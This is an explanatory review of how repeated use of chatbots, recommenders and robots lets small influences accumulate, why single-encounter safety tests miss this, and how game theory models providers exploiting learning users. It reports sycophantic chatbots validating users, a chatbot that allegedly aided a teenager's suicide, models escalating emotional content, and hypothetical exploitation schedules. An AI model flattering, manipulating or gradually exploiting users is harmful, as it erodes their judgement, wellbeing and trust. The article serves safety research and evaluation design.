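# Repeated interaction between people and AI systems: how influence accumulates and why single-encounter safety tests miss it

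## What carries over from one encounter with an AI system to the next

People rarely use an AI system just once. They return to the same chatbot, open the same feed every evening or work a whole season beside the same robot. Repeated interaction is a series of encounters between one person and one system in which earlier encounters affect later ones. Psychologists, computer scientists and safety researchers study it because an influence too small to matter in one encounter might build up over a hundred. It might also fade between encounters, meet resistance or stay small.

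An encounter is a single use of an AI system, such as a chat session, a visit to a feed, or a meeting with a robot. Carry-over is anything that remains in the person or the system after one encounter and affects the next. An adaptive user is a person who responds to the system differently as they gain experience with it, whether or not they intend to. Examples include someone who has learned to phrase questions so that a chatbot answers briefly, and someone who has stopped checking its answers without realizing it.

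A woman who asks a chatbot for personal advice every other day will have her fiftieth conversation with it 14 weeks after her first. In the first, she has to explain who the people in her life are, doesn't know what the chatbot is good at, and probably compares its reply with what her sister would have said. By the fiftieth, she has a settled view of how far to trust it and a habit of using it, and she may no longer talk to her sister about some things. By then the provider may also hold a page of notes about her and may have swapped in a newer model under the same name.

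Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran an experiment that resembled her first three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. One group had no chatbot. People in the other three held twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that was neutral, challenging or sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with and validate its user whether or not this is warranted. Language models tend to do this by default, so the researchers had to add a second step that removed affirming language from the replies to make the neutral version.

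They also wiped the chat history after every conversation, so any change between the first session and the twelfth was in the participants. Those who used the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot felt slightly better understood by it as the weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Their mood after a conversation and their certainty about their own views stayed the same or fell slightly.

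### Reading the trials

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a randomised trial, in which they assigned people to chatbots by chance. Groups formed this way are similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so the researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the chatbot. The trial is also a longitudinal study, one that measures the same people several times over weeks, months or years. A longitudinal study can still leave the cause of a difference unclear. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have done the harm, or people who were already doing badly may have used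 the chatbot more.

Each week, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how inclined people were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and how inclined they were to take it to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. To judge whether that is a lot given how much people differ anyway, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread. The result, written d, is the most common kind of effect size, and here it was 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.19 puts the average member of the sycophantic group above about 58 per cent of the neutral group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

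That effect is small. It also appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like a one-time shift than a gradual increase. The study leaves open whether such effects would grow or level off over months, and the case of the woman in April is well beyond the range of its data.

### What stays with the person

A change in belief can outlast the encounter that caused it, and a single encounter may be enough. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports on a chatbot built to help people see a past relationship differently. Of those who used it once, 61.7 per cent reported a sudden insight during the session, against 19.3 per cent of a control group that only filled in a survey. Among those who replied a week later, the figures were 55.7 and 22.8 per cent. The gap had shrunk from about 42 points to 33, so roughly three quarters of it remained, though the people who answer a follow-up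 may well be the ones the session had helped.

Preferences are harder to study, because a person who keeps using a system may simply have liked it from the start. One way to address this is to randomly assign how people use it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The researchers asked before and after whom each person would choose to talk to about a personal issue. People who could choose their topics sought emotional support in only 9.6 per cent of conversations; when personal topics were assigned, the share was 43.1 per cent. The study concludes that such support shifts preferences even in people who did not choose it. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by using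 the system, and it raises the awkward question of whether a system ought to serve the person's earlier or later preferences.

Trust also changes with repetition. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, and the increase was no different in the group whose chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Participants may have learned to get more out of the chatbot, or familiarity alone may have raised their ratings of its competence. The ratings are not enough to separate these explanations, and since everyone had five sessions, some of the rise may come from answering the same questions every day.

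Attachment followed a similar path in that trial. Reported closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 of a point per session, or 0.6 of a point from the first session to the last. The rise must eventually level off, because another 45 sessions at that rate would take ratings past the top of any ordinary rating scale. The five days of data don't show when that would happen.

People get better at using a system, but they can get worse at doing what it does for them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with earlier research on satellite navigation and people's ability to find their own way.

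Habits also carry over. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that, in a sample of accounts, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it cannot fall. The oldest accounts date from mid-October 2025 and the data stop at the end of May 2026, so the six-month figures can cover only people who joined in about the first six weeks. ChatGPT also changed over those months.

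Habits can also form offline. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that reported step counts among users of an exercise-coaching chatbot rose by about 67 with each additional day of enrolment. But time since enrolment accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in steps, and the study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so better weather would explain the trend about as well.

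### What stays in the system

The simplest thing that carries over on the AI system's side is stored memory. In one arm of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, software summarized each person's conversations at the end of the day and added the summary to the text the chatbot received before the next conversation. A user profile works similarly but can draw on material other than past conversations. In another arm, the researchers had a language model turn a long questionnaire into a description of the person, so that a high score for "need for cognition" became a statement that the person likes mental challenges. Both methods change the text the model uses to compose a reply, but not the model itself.

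Memory made little difference to what built up over five days. Closeness, perceived competence and perceived usefulness grew no faster with a chatbot that had memory than with one that had none. The one exception was the number of personal details people let slip in their messages, which rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. That result comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of things tested, so it may be chance. If the effect is real, it reinforces itself, because each extra detail adds to what the memory stores.

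After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one (d of about 0.4 for the questionnaire version). That gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day, so a test limited to the first day would have shown only that personalisation made people less willing to take advice.

Retraining has a deeper effect because it changes the model for everyone. A system's policy is the rule that determines how it responds to an input, such as what it replies in a conversation or which videos it lists for someone with a given viewing history. A reward is a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to raise that number. For chatbots, much of the reward comes from people. In training on human feedback, raters compare or score replies, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the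 chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. If the developer includes the reactions of ordinary users, what people liked in this year's encounters helps to shape next year's chatbot.

### Turns, sessions and model versions

Carry-over works on three time scales, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Carryover is fastest between turns within a session. The chatbot receives the whole conversation so far before each reply, so a drift in tone can reinforce itself within minutes. In a two-day pilot, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and they rewrote its instructions to prevent this.

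When sessions are spread over weeks, the gaps between them matter as much as the conversations, because people sleep, see friends, hear other opinions and find out whether the advice worked. Mitchell and colleagues compare two users. One brings up depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation and may be curious about the subject, while the other brings them up once a week for ten weeks and may be ill. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, so a model that tracks text but not elapsed time could miss the difference.

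Influence carries over most slowly from one model version to the next. Suppose users get used to one version agreeing with them and then rate agreeable replies more highly, and the developer trains the next version on those ratings. The new version will agree more, and later ratings will favor agreement even more. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual training methods assume fixed human preferences, an assumption that fails here.

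Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports part of this loop. In it, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose after three short exchanges with each chatbot, so the taste for agreement didn't need weeks of exposure to appear. The loop also requires exposure to strengthen that taste, which the experiment did not test. If exposure doesn't strengthen it, training on ratings would still produce agreeable chatbots, but they would reflect what people already liked and would not get steadily worse because earlier versions had changed people's tastes.

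### Chatbots, recommenders and robots

Training on human feedback pushes chatbots towards replies that people rate well. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A weekly user may send one message or a thousand, so this figure doesn't show how heavily people use it. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI daily. It is also getting harder to tell where one encounter ends and the next begins. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that it introduced in September 2026, run continuously and can flag something in a person's email or calendar without being asked.

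Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show people. Their reward usually comes from user behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and return visits. Encounters are short and, for many people, happen several times a day. The user does not have to ask for anything, because the ranking is ready when the app opens. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system tuned to immediate engagement can encourage use that conflicts with a person's long-term well-being. Part of the difficulty is that the reward rises in the same way whether the system has found what somebody wanted or changed what they want. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) mentions research that tries to estimate and penalise such changes.

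Robots act on the physical world, and their designers typically reward them for finishing a task quickly and safely. How often people encounter a robot depends on its job. A factory worker may share a bench with a robotic arm on every shift, while a hospital visitor passes a delivery cart once. People often carry over a prediction of what the robot will do. Someone who has learned that the cart always stops will start to walk in front of it, and so will no longer behave like the pedestrians the designers tested it on.

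### Influence, manipulation and benefit

All the carry-over in people described so far is influence, meaning that using the system changed what somebody believed, wanted or did. Manipulation is the kind of influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving them, hiding the system's purpose or exploiting a weakness. Some definitions also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a recommender that has merely drifted towards whatever keeps people watching. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* proposes questions that don't depend on intent: did users understand the purpose of a recommendation, did they consider real alternatives, and could they decline or revise it? These questions are easier to apply to one piece of advice than to fifty. Mitchell and colleagues note that research on manipulative chatbots has focused on what is visible within a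 session, and that persuasion spread in small amounts over many sessions is harder to detect.

Much of what carries over is welcome. Pupils of a language tutor, for example, need to remember what they learned in earlier lessons. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a well-being app that people used about three and a half days a week. Resilience and a sense of belonging rose among users and stayed roughly level in the control group.

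Trust is beneficial when it is calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its accuracy warrants. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this after the fifth session. They asked people to accept or reject a chatbot's ideas for new uses of a household object, some plausible and some impossible, and let them believe that a bonus depended partly on the plausible ones. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas than the control group did (d of 0.17) and no more of the impossible ones. The result for plausible ideas was exploratory and may not hold up. If it does, five days with a chatbot that remembered them made people more willing to accept its suggestions, but not noticeably easier to mislead.

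## The argument that single-encounter tests miss cumulative harm

In most safety tests of chatbots, a tester sends the model a prompt, grades the reply and moves on to the next prompt. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that this practice misses a class of harm they call interaction harm. This is a gradual change in someone's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that comes from repeated use and can't be traced to any one output. They give the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the companion could gradually change how the student makes decisions and how much the student depends on it emotionally.

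The example is easy to imagine, which is different from its being common. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. Each encounter leaves some effect on the person.
2. Enough of that effect is still present at the next encounter for the effects to add up.
3. The sum can be harmful even when no single part is.
4. A test of one encounter cannot reveal the sum.

If all four premises hold, a system can pass every single-encounter test and still harm the people who use it for a year. The premise about retention, the share of an encounter's effect that is still present at the next one, matters most to the argument and has the least evidence.

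### Whether encounters push the same way

Plenty of evidence shows that one conversation can change an opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked aloud with a language model changed their opinions relative to a control group, even when the researchers had not told the model to persuade anyone.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a qualification. Across its conditions, people who had discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely than a control group to end up on the model's side. But the large shifts came from models that researchers had instructed to argue a position, not from those that discussed the topic naturally. Most persuasion experiments give such instructions, which makes them unlike ordinary use, where people ask a chatbot about unrelated topics and it isn't trying to persuade them.

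Effects also have to point in roughly the same direction to add up. A chatbot that argued for one policy every day would meet this condition. So would one that agreed with everybody, because it would push supporters of the policy further in favour and opponents further against. Each person would drift steadily while the group average stayed the same, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find no effect.

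Each exposure may also add less than the one before. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked opinions turn by turn in long conversations between people and language models. Both sides changed their stance less often as the conversation went on, and from turn 21 they mostly kept the same one. A new conversation a week later might restart this process, or it might have less effect because the person has already heard the arguments.

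### The arithmetic of retention

An illustration with invented numbers shows why retention matters so much. Suppose every encounter moves a person by 0.02 SD in the same direction, and a share r of the accumulated effect is left when the next encounter begins. After two encounters the total is 0.02 + 0.02r, after three it is 0.02 + 0.02r + 0.02r², and as the encounters continue it approaches a ceiling of

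0.02 / (1 − r).

The ceiling is 0.04 SD when r = 0.5, which hardly anyone would worry about, but a full SD when r = 0.98. The table gives the totals for these and some other values of r.

| Retention (r) | After 12 encounters | After 50 encounters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
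| 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | none |

The bottom three rows look much alike after 12 encounters, so it would be hard to distinguish an effect that levels off at 0.4 SD from one that never levels off in a trial of that length. The total also depends on whether the encounters push in the same direction. If each pushed at random one way or the other, the typical total at r = 0.98 would be about 0.1 SD instead of 1 SD.

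A trial needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD after a single encounter, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. That total of 78,000 is slightly more than the 76,977 people recruited for the three very large experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). If r were 0.98, a trial that measured people after 12 encounters would need only about 340 per group.

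A single-encounter test can detect a very small effect, so the size of the effect alone doesn't justify the premise that such a test cannot reveal the sum. Measuring each person before and after the conversation removes most of the noise from differences between people. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face*, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. With opinions that steady, about 4,600 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.02 SD, which is expensive but feasible. But measuring the effect only once, straight after one encounter, gives no information about r, however many people take part. A team that had measured the effect as exactly 0.02 SD would still not know whether to expect a total of 0.04 SD or 1 SD.

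### How long AI persuasion lasts

The best evidence on whether changes in opinion last comes from the few persuasion experiments in which researchers question participants again later. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, found that nearly all experiments measured opinions immediately after exposure.

A well-known exception is a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories. The reduction was still present after about ten days and after two months. According to the survey, later follow-ups of a month or more found that an important part of the shift in political attitudes and candidate preferences also lasted.

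OpenAI got a much weaker result when it tested the voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, a week later, the effect on hypothetical party preferences was 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI audio clips. Participants heard the opposing case only after completing the follow-up survey, so hearing it can't explain why so little of the effect remained. Party preference may be harder to change for long than a view about one policy.

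Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments produced figures in between. A month after people in Britain discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, 36 per cent of the immediate effect on their views remained in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in another.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with debating champions, professional canvassers and ordinary people in text conversations about British policies. In September 2026, a median of ten months later, 2,782 participants, roughly two thirds of the original group, rated the same policies again. Among those who returned, the AI models had moved opinion by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale straight after the conversation. At the follow-up, 1.9 points remained (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14 per cent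 of the initial effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

The same team had also compared AI with canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. AI raised far more at the time, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The team had not preregistered the follow-up analyses, so those results call for a little more caution than the original ones.

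A follow-up measures retention over a month or a year, while r in the formula is retention between one encounter and the next. If an effect fades at a steady rate, keeping 36 to 42 per cent over a month means keeping about 97 per cent over a day. At that rate, with the illustration's 0.02 SD per encounter, a monthly user would level off at about 0.03 SD and a weekly user at about 0.1. The woman who asks for advice every other day would reach a little over 0.3, and a daily user 0.6 to 0.7. An effect that mostly fades within a month could therefore build up in a daily user to about thirty times the effect of a single encounter.

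But the effect probably doesn't fade at a steady rate. If 42 per cent of it survived each month, less than a tenth of one per cent would remain after ten months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues found 14 per cent in their later study. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the gap is very wide. More likely, much of the effect disappears in the first days or weeks and the rest fades slowly.

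The part of each effect that fades slowly matters a good deal for the argument because it can accumulate. If 300 daily encounters over ten months each have an immediate effect of 0.02 SD, and at least 14 per cent of each effect remains at the end, the total is at least 300 × 0.02 × 0.14, or 0.84 SD, however quickly the rest fades. The uncertainty is large, since the same calculation gives about 0.2 SD at one end of the confidence interval and 1.5 SD at the other.

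All these totals assume that each encounter adds its full effect, no matter how many came before. That is impossible for large effects, since three hundred conversations that each produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points would move a person 570 points on a 100-point scale. It is unknown when the effects stop adding up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects.

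*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question. Italian adults debated one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and after each session reported how far it had changed their opinion. Every participant talked to a model, though, so the data can't show how opinions would have changed without one.

### Harmless parts and harmful sums

The easiest premise to accept is that changes which are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a questionnaire flags anyone who scores more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average as needing help, and scores follow a bell curve. About 2.3 per cent of people are over the line. Moving everybody up by 0.02 SD raises this to 2.4 per cent, which nobody would notice. Fifty such shifts move everybody up by 1 SD and raise it to about 16 per cent. Whether a shift of a given size is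 harmful depends on what has shifted. If people became 1 SD more confident in a chatbot's recipes, for example, it would do little damage.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe several ways harm could emerge over time. Slightly biased answers, repeated often enough, might affect whom a manager hires. Very empathetic replies might lead to an unhealthy attachment. Some model behaviours, such as claiming to have human desires, also appear only after several turns. A tester can find these behaviours by running a longer conversation without a human participant, because they don't depend on effects building up in a person.

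*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026), a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, reports that clinicians increasingly describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also describes less visible harms, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop without a single message that a test would flag as unsafe.

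The most serious cases in the article fit the argument less well. A 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot allegedly gave him practical help towards the end. A message offering such help is dangerous by itself, and a test of single replies ought to catch a model that sends it. But the test wouldn't show how months of conversation led up to that message. We also can't tell from cases how many people would have become ill anyway, which is why Morrin wants better records.

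Some tests do cover longer conversations. Morrin describes one with 12 turns, in which another model scores each reply for whether it confirms a delusion, enables harm or offers help. OpenAI published results from a 40-turn test in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version was steadier. These tests are real progress on drift within a conversation, but each still covers only one encounter, and a scripted user can't show harms such as lost sleep. According to Morrin, harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

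### Elapsed time, reversals and who comes back

Even a very large or very long test of one encounter would miss some things regardless of the size of the effect, including the time that passes between conversations. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts once a week for ten weeks. A tester who pastes those ten messages into a single conversation removes the ten-week span, which was the worrying part. Adding dates to the messages may not solve the problem, because most of the research that Mitchell and colleagues review finds that language models reason poorly about elapsed time even when they have exact dates.

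An effect can also reverse over time. Clickbait attracts attention at first but may leave people worse off later, so a test that measured only the first visit would count it as a success. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, early appeal faded. In both cases, a larger sample at the first encounter would only make researchers more confident in a misleading result.

Morrin suggests that a common safety measure might have this flaw. Many chatbots stop a conversation abruptly when the user mentions suicide, and a tester checking for dangerous replies will mark this as a pass. But in psychotherapy, treatment that ends too early is associated with poorer outcomes, and on crisis lines an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm the caller and arrange further care. Morrin adds that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule does harm. But it gives developers a reason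 to find out what happens to people after the refusal.

Single-encounter tests also include people who would never have returned, while long-term effects fall on those who do. If one person in ten is moved by 0.2 SD and the other nine not at all, the test finds an average effect of 0.02 SD. If only the affected tenth keep using the system, the average effect among regular users is 0.2 SD from the start, ten times what the test found. The test can also overstate the harm to regular users if the people whom a system upsets stop using it and those it suits stay.

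Longitudinal studies also have this problem. In the study by Carrillo and colleagues, 2,644 people registered, 814 completed all four weekly conversations and 770 remained after quality checks. People willing to argue with a chatbot about climate change every week for four weeks are probably unusual in other ways. Researchers can reduce the problem by randomly assigning people to conditions, comparing how many leave each one, and following up with those who stop. People using a system on the market, however, choose for themselves whether to keep using it.

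### Decay and monitoring as objections

Whether the decay of effects answers the argument depends on how fast they fade compared with how often the person returns, and on whether later encounters push the same way. As the figures for daily use show, the fact that most of an effect is gone after a month isn't enough to rule out accumulation.

A better version of the objection is that, in ordinary life, people hear other opinions between encounters, and few discuss the same policy with a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted in 2025 that people would keep up long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey. This seems right for political opinions, and it is a good reason not to treat the 0.84 SD above as a forecast. The objection is weaker for changes in how people use the system itself, because even if they discuss a different subject each day, every encounter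 is another occasion to trust the chatbot, confide in it or let it do the work. If influence accumulates, it is more likely to do so in trust and habits than in views on housing policy. Follow-ups to persuasion experiments provide little evidence of how well trust or habits persist.

The other objection is that ordinary monitoring after release may be enough. A provider has dated records of millions of conversations, far more than any trial could collect, from people using the system for their own purposes. Rare problems are much easier to find in such records. Monitoring has also worked before. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in a long conversation with a journalist, Microsoft acknowledged that longer conversations were more likely to deviate from the intended tone and temporarily limited their length.

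In that case the problem was visible in the text, but much of what worries Morrin is not. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Records of use also lack a comparison group, so they can't separate the effects of heavy use from its causes. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. This helps researchers learn about users' states of mind but doesn't provide the missing comparison group.

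Morrin's proposal is closer to medical monitoring of a treatment. Clinicians would report episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, patients could consent to donate their conversations, and researchers would ideally link these to health records, including hospital admissions and changes in medication. Experiments could then compare different chatbot settings, such as more and less sycophantic versions. These experiments would go beyond ordinary monitoring, and researchers could use them to answer questions that they can't answer from a provider's records.

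Monitoring also has to be quick. In the illustration with r = 0.98, a person reaches 90 per cent of the ceiling after about 114 encounters, or less than four months of daily use. A provider that reviewed its records once a year would find that its heaviest users had already undergone most of the change.

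## Repeated games between users and AI systems

An AI system influences the people who use it every day, but they also notice bad treatment, change how they behave and sometimes leave. A provider that expects this has a reason to treat them well. Economists study such relationships as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can base each decision on what happened before. These models show when the prospect of future encounters protects a user, and how each side can exploit the way the other learns.

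### Trust with and without a future

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. One player, the sender, receives $10 and may pass any part of it to a second player, the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes on, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the two play once and care only about money, the receiver will keep everything. The sender expects this and sends nothing, so both miss out on a gain. In practice, people typically send about half, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). Someone who confides in a chatbot, or lets it choose a product for them, is in the sender's position.

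Repetition changes the receiver's incentives, because a receiver who keeps everything in one round may get nothing in the next. How much that matters depends on the discount factor (δ), the value now of receiving 1 in the next round. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. At δ = 0.9, receiving 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The sender's threat to stop sending is a conditional strategy, a rule that makes a player's next move depend on earlier ones. The harshest is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other fails to do so once, then never cooperates again. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which describes how it won his computer tournaments.

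In 1971 James Friedman proved that players who are patient enough can use such threats to sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than a one-shot equilibrium would. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1986. Economists call these results folk theorems because versions of them circulated by word of mouth before anyone published a proof.

The folk theorem also allows outcomes in which the provider keeps nearly all the gains and the user is barely better off than without the product. Never trusting anyone is an equilibrium too. So repetition makes good treatment possible, but the players' expectations help determine whether it happens.

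If both players know which round is the last, the threat can't deter the receiver in that round, and the receiver will keep everything. The receiver then has no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that reputation can sustain cooperation for most of a long game with a known end if there is a small chance that one of the players always returns cooperation. Even a selfish player then gains by imitating such a player until the end is near.

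### When honesty pays the provider

In an example with invented numbers, honest service earns a provider 2 a round from each user. Exploitation, such as recommending worse products that pay a commission, earns 5 a round until the user notices and leaves for good. Which earns more overall depends on whether the user notices, and how soon.

Honest service is worth 2/(1 − δ) to the provider in the long run, where δ is the discount factor. If the user always notices exploitation at once, it is worth 5 in the first round and nothing afterward. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as exploitation when 2/(1 − δ) is at least 5, which requires δ to be at least 0.6.

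Now suppose that the user notices with probability q in each round. Exploitation is then worth

5 / (1 − δ(1 − q)),

which is more than honesty is worth whenever q is below 3(1 − δ)/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 20 and the threshold is 1/6. If the user has an even chance of noticing in each round, exploitation is worth only about 9, but if the chance is 1 in 20 it is worth more than 34.

| Discount factor (δ) | Exploitation pays if q is below | Average rounds to notice at that q |
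|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 66 |

A more patient provider has more to lose, so users can be less alert and still deter exploitation. But if they never notice it, the provider benefits from exploiting them at every discount factor. Repetition therefore protects users only against harm they can notice, and a shift of 0.02 SD per encounter is far too small to notice as it happens. Even noticing may not protect users if they like what is happening. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, so a provider would have little reason to fear that excessive agreement would drive people away.

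### Where AI products depart from the example

A provider often sets one policy for millions of people who differ in how much they notice. Suppose some users see through exploitation at once and the others never do. At δ = 0.9, the provider earns 5 from exploiting each vigilant user, 50 from exploiting each of the others, and 20 from serving any user honestly. Exploiting everyone therefore earns more than serving everyone honestly unless at least two thirds of users are vigilant. A vigilant minority can protect themselves by leaving, but this doesn't protect the people who stay. If the provider can tell the two groups apart, it can earn even more by serving the vigilant users honestly and exploiting the rest.

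Large numbers can also help users, because users can warn each other. If each of a million users has a 1 in 100,000 chance of noticing in a given round, about ten will notice, and a newspaper story could alert the others. Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that a patient player who meets a long series of short-lived opponents can benefit from a reputation for sticking to a policy. In their model, though, later opponents see how the player behaved towards earlier ones. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private and may be personalised, so one user's experience is a poor guide to another's.

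Conditional strategies also require memory. A provider can keep a complete record of what a user did, while the user has only a general impression and perhaps some old chats. Someone who has forgotten what a chatbot recommended in March can't hold the provider to account when the recommendation turns out badly in September.

The opponent may also change. When a provider replaces a model but keeps the product's name, a year of good experience with the old model is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. A provider about to withdraw a product knows roughly when the last round will be, and by then a user's threat to leave has little effect. The provider still has a reason to behave well if it needs a good reputation for its next product.

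A user who leaves may also lose years of saved conversations, settings that took months to get right or a companion they have grown fond of. If people who notice exploitation leave only some of the time, the threshold applies to q multiplied by their chance of leaving. For a user who notices in one round out of three and then leaves one time in three, that product is 1/9, which makes exploitation worthwhile again at δ = 0.9.

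### A planner against a learner

In the example, users either notice exploitation or don't. Many people probably judge a product by their overall experience with it, and a provider could plan with that in mind. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyzes what a forward-looking player can gain against one who learns from experience.

Deng and colleagues start from the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Roboticists use the same kind of model to plan around people's reactions. The Stackelberg value is the most that the first player can earn per round by committing. In the repeated version, the learner is "no-regret", meaning that over a long game it does about as well as if it had stuck to the best single option throughout. Deng and colleagues prove that a forward-looking player can earn at least very nearly the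 Stackelberg value against any such learner. The player only has to keep playing a slightly adjusted version of the best commitment until the learner settles on the best response.

Whether the planner can earn more depends on how the learner learns. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the option with the best total payoff so far. Another invented game shows how a provider could take advantage of a user who chooses this way. In each round, the provider gives good or exploitative service, and the user relies on the product, uses it lightly or stays away.

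| User's choice | Good service: user gets / provider gets | Exploitation: user gets / provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on it | 2 / 2 | −4 / 5 |
| Use it lightly | 1 / 1 | −1 / 4 |
| Stay away | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The provider does best by committing to exploit the user in a random quarter of rounds. Relying on the product is then still the user's best choice, but only barely. Over 100 rounds, the provider earns about 275 and the user about 50.

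Now suppose that the provider gives good service for 50 rounds and exploits the user for the next 50, and that the user can always tell how each option would have turned out. After the first 50 rounds, the running total is 100 for relying on the product and 50 for light use. The total for relying falls below the total for light use after 17 rounds of exploitation, and the total for light use stays above zero until the last round. The user therefore relies on the product for 67 rounds, uses it lightly for 33 and never stays away. The provider earns 317 and the user ends up with −1.

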